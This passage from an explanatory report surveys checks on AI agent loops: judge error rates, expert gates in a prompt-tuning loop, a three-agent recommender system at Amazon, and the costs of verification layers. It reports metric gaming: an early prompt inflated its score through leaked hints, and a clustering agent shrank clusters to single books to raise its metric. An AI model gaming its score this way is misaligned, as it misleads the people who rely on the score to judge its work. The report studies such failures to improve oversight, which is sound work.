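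*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) confirmed this limit and measured how the check's error rate depends on the agent. About 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. GPT-4o's accepted work can still be more reliable because the model writes far fewer wrong programs. But a team that upgrades its agent should measure the check's false acceptance rate again, since the new agent's errors may be harder to detect.

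Adding more AI judges doesn't reliably reduce the acceptance of wrong answers. In Iyengar's data, a third of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority vote of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and hardly changed the share of problems solved. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, majority voting lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. It raised the share of questions solved by 1.2 percentage points with 4 attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

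### Gates built on an expert's discoveries

Checks are more likely to catch different errors if they examine different evidence. Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, used three kinds of check in an autoresearch loop, in which an agent improved a prompt shared by three language models. The language models read quotations from cognitive science and rated whether the author treats certain mathematical models as descriptions of the mind or only as useful tools, on a scale from 0 to 100 divided into seven bands.

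The loop's score combined two standard measures of agreement between raters. An early prompt scored 0.81, partly because the models placed about 98% of their ratings exactly in the middle of a band instead of using the finer scale. The prompt also named one band as the default and gave each band's approximate frequency, so the models' instructions already included the expected result.

The domain expert discovered both problems by reading sample ratings and auditing the prompt between sessions. A loop that looked only at the score could not have found them, because both made the score higher. The expert removed the hints, and the loop began to accept a change only if it passed four gates:

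- The score had to rise.
- The share of ratings away from the middle of a band could fall by at most two percentage points.
- Agreement on the position within a band could fall by at most 0.02.
- At most one more record could fail checks of its format and consistency.

The final prompt scored 0.76 on held-out quotations, lower than the early prompt. The share of ratings away from the middle rose from about 10% to 56% when the gates were added and was near 54% in the final version, so the lower score is probably a more accurate measure of agreement.

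The final round provides little evidence that the additional gates help. The loop accepted one change and rejected three, but all three had scored below the accepted version, so the score rule alone would have rejected them. The expert's audits made the clearest difference. Kucuk and colleagues had only one expert to label the reference quotations, and they acknowledge that the three models may agree because of biases in their training data, which none of the four gates could detect.

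### Three agents in place of one

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a layered system at Amazon in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*. Over twelve weeks, they ran more than 220 experiments on two parts of a book recommendation service. In the part that needed more computing, each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors. The score was the share of cases in which six recommendations included the customer's next purchase.

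At first, a single "Researcher" agent rewrote the training code and kept the changes that improved the score. The team later added a "Code Fixer" agent, which repairs each program before it runs, and a "Criticizer" agent, which suggests a new direction when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments.

| Arrangement | Best score | Compared with engineers' version |
|---|---|---|
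| Engineers' version, after four weeks of work | 3.79% | 1.00× |
| Researcher alone | 4.17% | 1.10× |
| Researcher and Code Fixer | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| Researcher, Code Fixer and Criticizer | 6.90% | 1.82× |

On its first use, the Code Fixer corrected 14 hidden bugs in one program, including one that would have left seven of eight processors idle for more than ten hours. The team had previously tried a reviewer that described bugs for the Researcher to fix, but abandoned it after it returned 14 unreadable replies in a row. The Code Fixer avoids this problem by editing the code directly.

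The Criticizer gave its most useful advice after five experiments with shrinking gains. It blamed the input data instead of the model and told the Researcher to represent in that data which books people buy together. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three experiments.

The table can't show how much each agent contributed, because the team added them one after another instead of assigning experiments to arrangements at random, and each later arrangement built on earlier discoveries. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that the additional experiments might explain part of the gain. The 6.90% also comes from the most favourable of 11 evaluation dates. The average was 6.18%, so if 5.48% is typical of the previous arrangement, the gain from the last step would be about half as large. The 14 bugs are stronger evidence for the Code Fixer, because the team could identify each one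 in the code.

In the other part of the service, a single agent grouped books into clusters. It raised the score by making the clusters ever smaller, until many held a single book, which Chandran and colleagues call "metric fixation". The team added limits and further measures, but none of the 15 runs met all three criteria for a usable result. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the criteria conflict, and a person designed a solution outside the model.

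This part of the service had no Criticizer, so its results do not show that one would fail to prevent metric fixation. The three-agent system had only one score to optimise, so metric fixation could not arise in the same form. But none of the three agents was assigned to check whether that score was the right one.

### What each layer costs

Every layer uses computing power, adds delay and rejects some good work, and some also take up people's time. Computing costs are the easiest to measure. Anthropic's harness with a planner and an evaluator cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but a review can be far cheaper. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 designs on seven coding models, using subsets of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the range of average gains for three groups of designs, in percentage points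 of tasks solved, and their cost relative to an agent without the added layer:

| Added layer | Terminal-Bench: gain | Terminal-Bench: cost | SWE-bench: gain | SWE-bench: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to check the work | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
| The harness rejects the agent's completion claim and tells it to keep working | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
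| A separate critic inspects and tests the work, and the agent revises it | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

The critic was the best value on Terminal-Bench, where it improved results more than the rejections did and cost much less. More rounds or critics added at most another 3.5 points there. Some losses don't show up in the averages. One design that made the agent run and check its work again lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's success rate on Terminal-Bench by 10.7 points. Some of these differences between models may be due to chance, because each task had only three trials. Zhang and colleagues compared each kind of layer with no layer, so adding the gains together doesn't give the gain from a harness that uses every layer.

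Delay depends on whether the harness runs the checks in sequence or at the same time. If tests take 10 minutes and a review takes 20, running them in sequence takes 30 minutes. Running them at the same time takes 20, but some reviews will then cover work that the tests would have rejected. Chandran and colleagues suggest inspecting work before it runs if a failed run wastes hours, and undoing bad changes if runs are cheap. Their two systems differed about 760-fold in cost per experiment, but they note that two systems are not enough to prove a general rule.

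Rejecting good work does the most harm when the agent has only one attempt. Iyengar analysed agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues, with an AI reviewer deciding which fixes to submit. With one attempt per issue, the reviewer lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected correct fixes. It became useful when there were several attempts per issue. But if a wrong fix does more harm than no fix, the reviewer may be worthwhile even with one attempt.

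AI reviews don't necessarily save people much time either. In the example with two independent reviewers, a person who checks everything the reviewers accept still has to read 82 of the 100 pieces, including 19 wrong ones, and never sees the 7 correct pieces the reviewers rejected.

### Testing a layer by removing it

A team can test whether a layer adds reliability by running the same tasks with and without it, leaving the rest of the system unchanged, and comparing both sets of results with a reliable answer key. Testing the layer alone isn't enough, because it may catch only errors that another layer also catches.

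If a check only accepts or rejects finished work, the team can measure what it adds without running the agent again. The team records every check's verdict on the same work, including work that another check has already rejected, and counts the pieces that only this check rejected. In the earlier example, a second independent reviewer rejects 4.8 more wrong pieces per 100 and 3.3 more correct ones. Ignoring running costs, the second reviewer is worth having if letting a wrong piece through is at least 0.7 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. A second reviewer that makes exactly the same errors as the first adds expense without changing any results.

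A layer that gives feedback or changes the agent's instructions has to be tested by actually removing it, because the agent would have produced different work without it. In such tests on several systems, the results depended heavily on the task. *Veritas*, a 2026 paper on automatically generating checks for agents' work, measured how well its system's verdicts agreed with the correct ones. Removing the part that supplies unstated domain rules lowered agreement from 0.787 to 0.472 on customer-service tasks but made no difference on the coding tasks in SWE-bench, so a test on code alone would have missed its benefit.

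*FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers. Removing its check of the experimental design raised the share of false support in its verdicts from 6.8% to 12.7%. Removing the step that runs the papers' code raised the share less, from 6.5% to 8.0% on the 28 papers with code. Running code is often slow, so that step might not be worth the time for every paper.

*Vestrum* (2026) describes a system that chooses its own layers by adding checks to a harness and keeping those that measurably help. On one benchmark, it kept a gate that tests a rule before the agent commits to it, but not reviewers that audited the final answer. Switching the gate off lowered the score from 70.8 to 64.1. A simplified version of this search, without several of its safeguards, found three apparent gains on one task that disappeared when the task was run again. A team that chooses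 layers this way should therefore confirm the chosen set on new tasks.

Rare errors require larger tests. The *Proof-or-Stop* experiment ran 1,800 cases per version and found 14 errors in one version and 2 in another. If a layer prevents one error in 1,000 tasks, a removal test on 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no such error. Planting known faults is a more practical way to test these layers, as it is for human approval.
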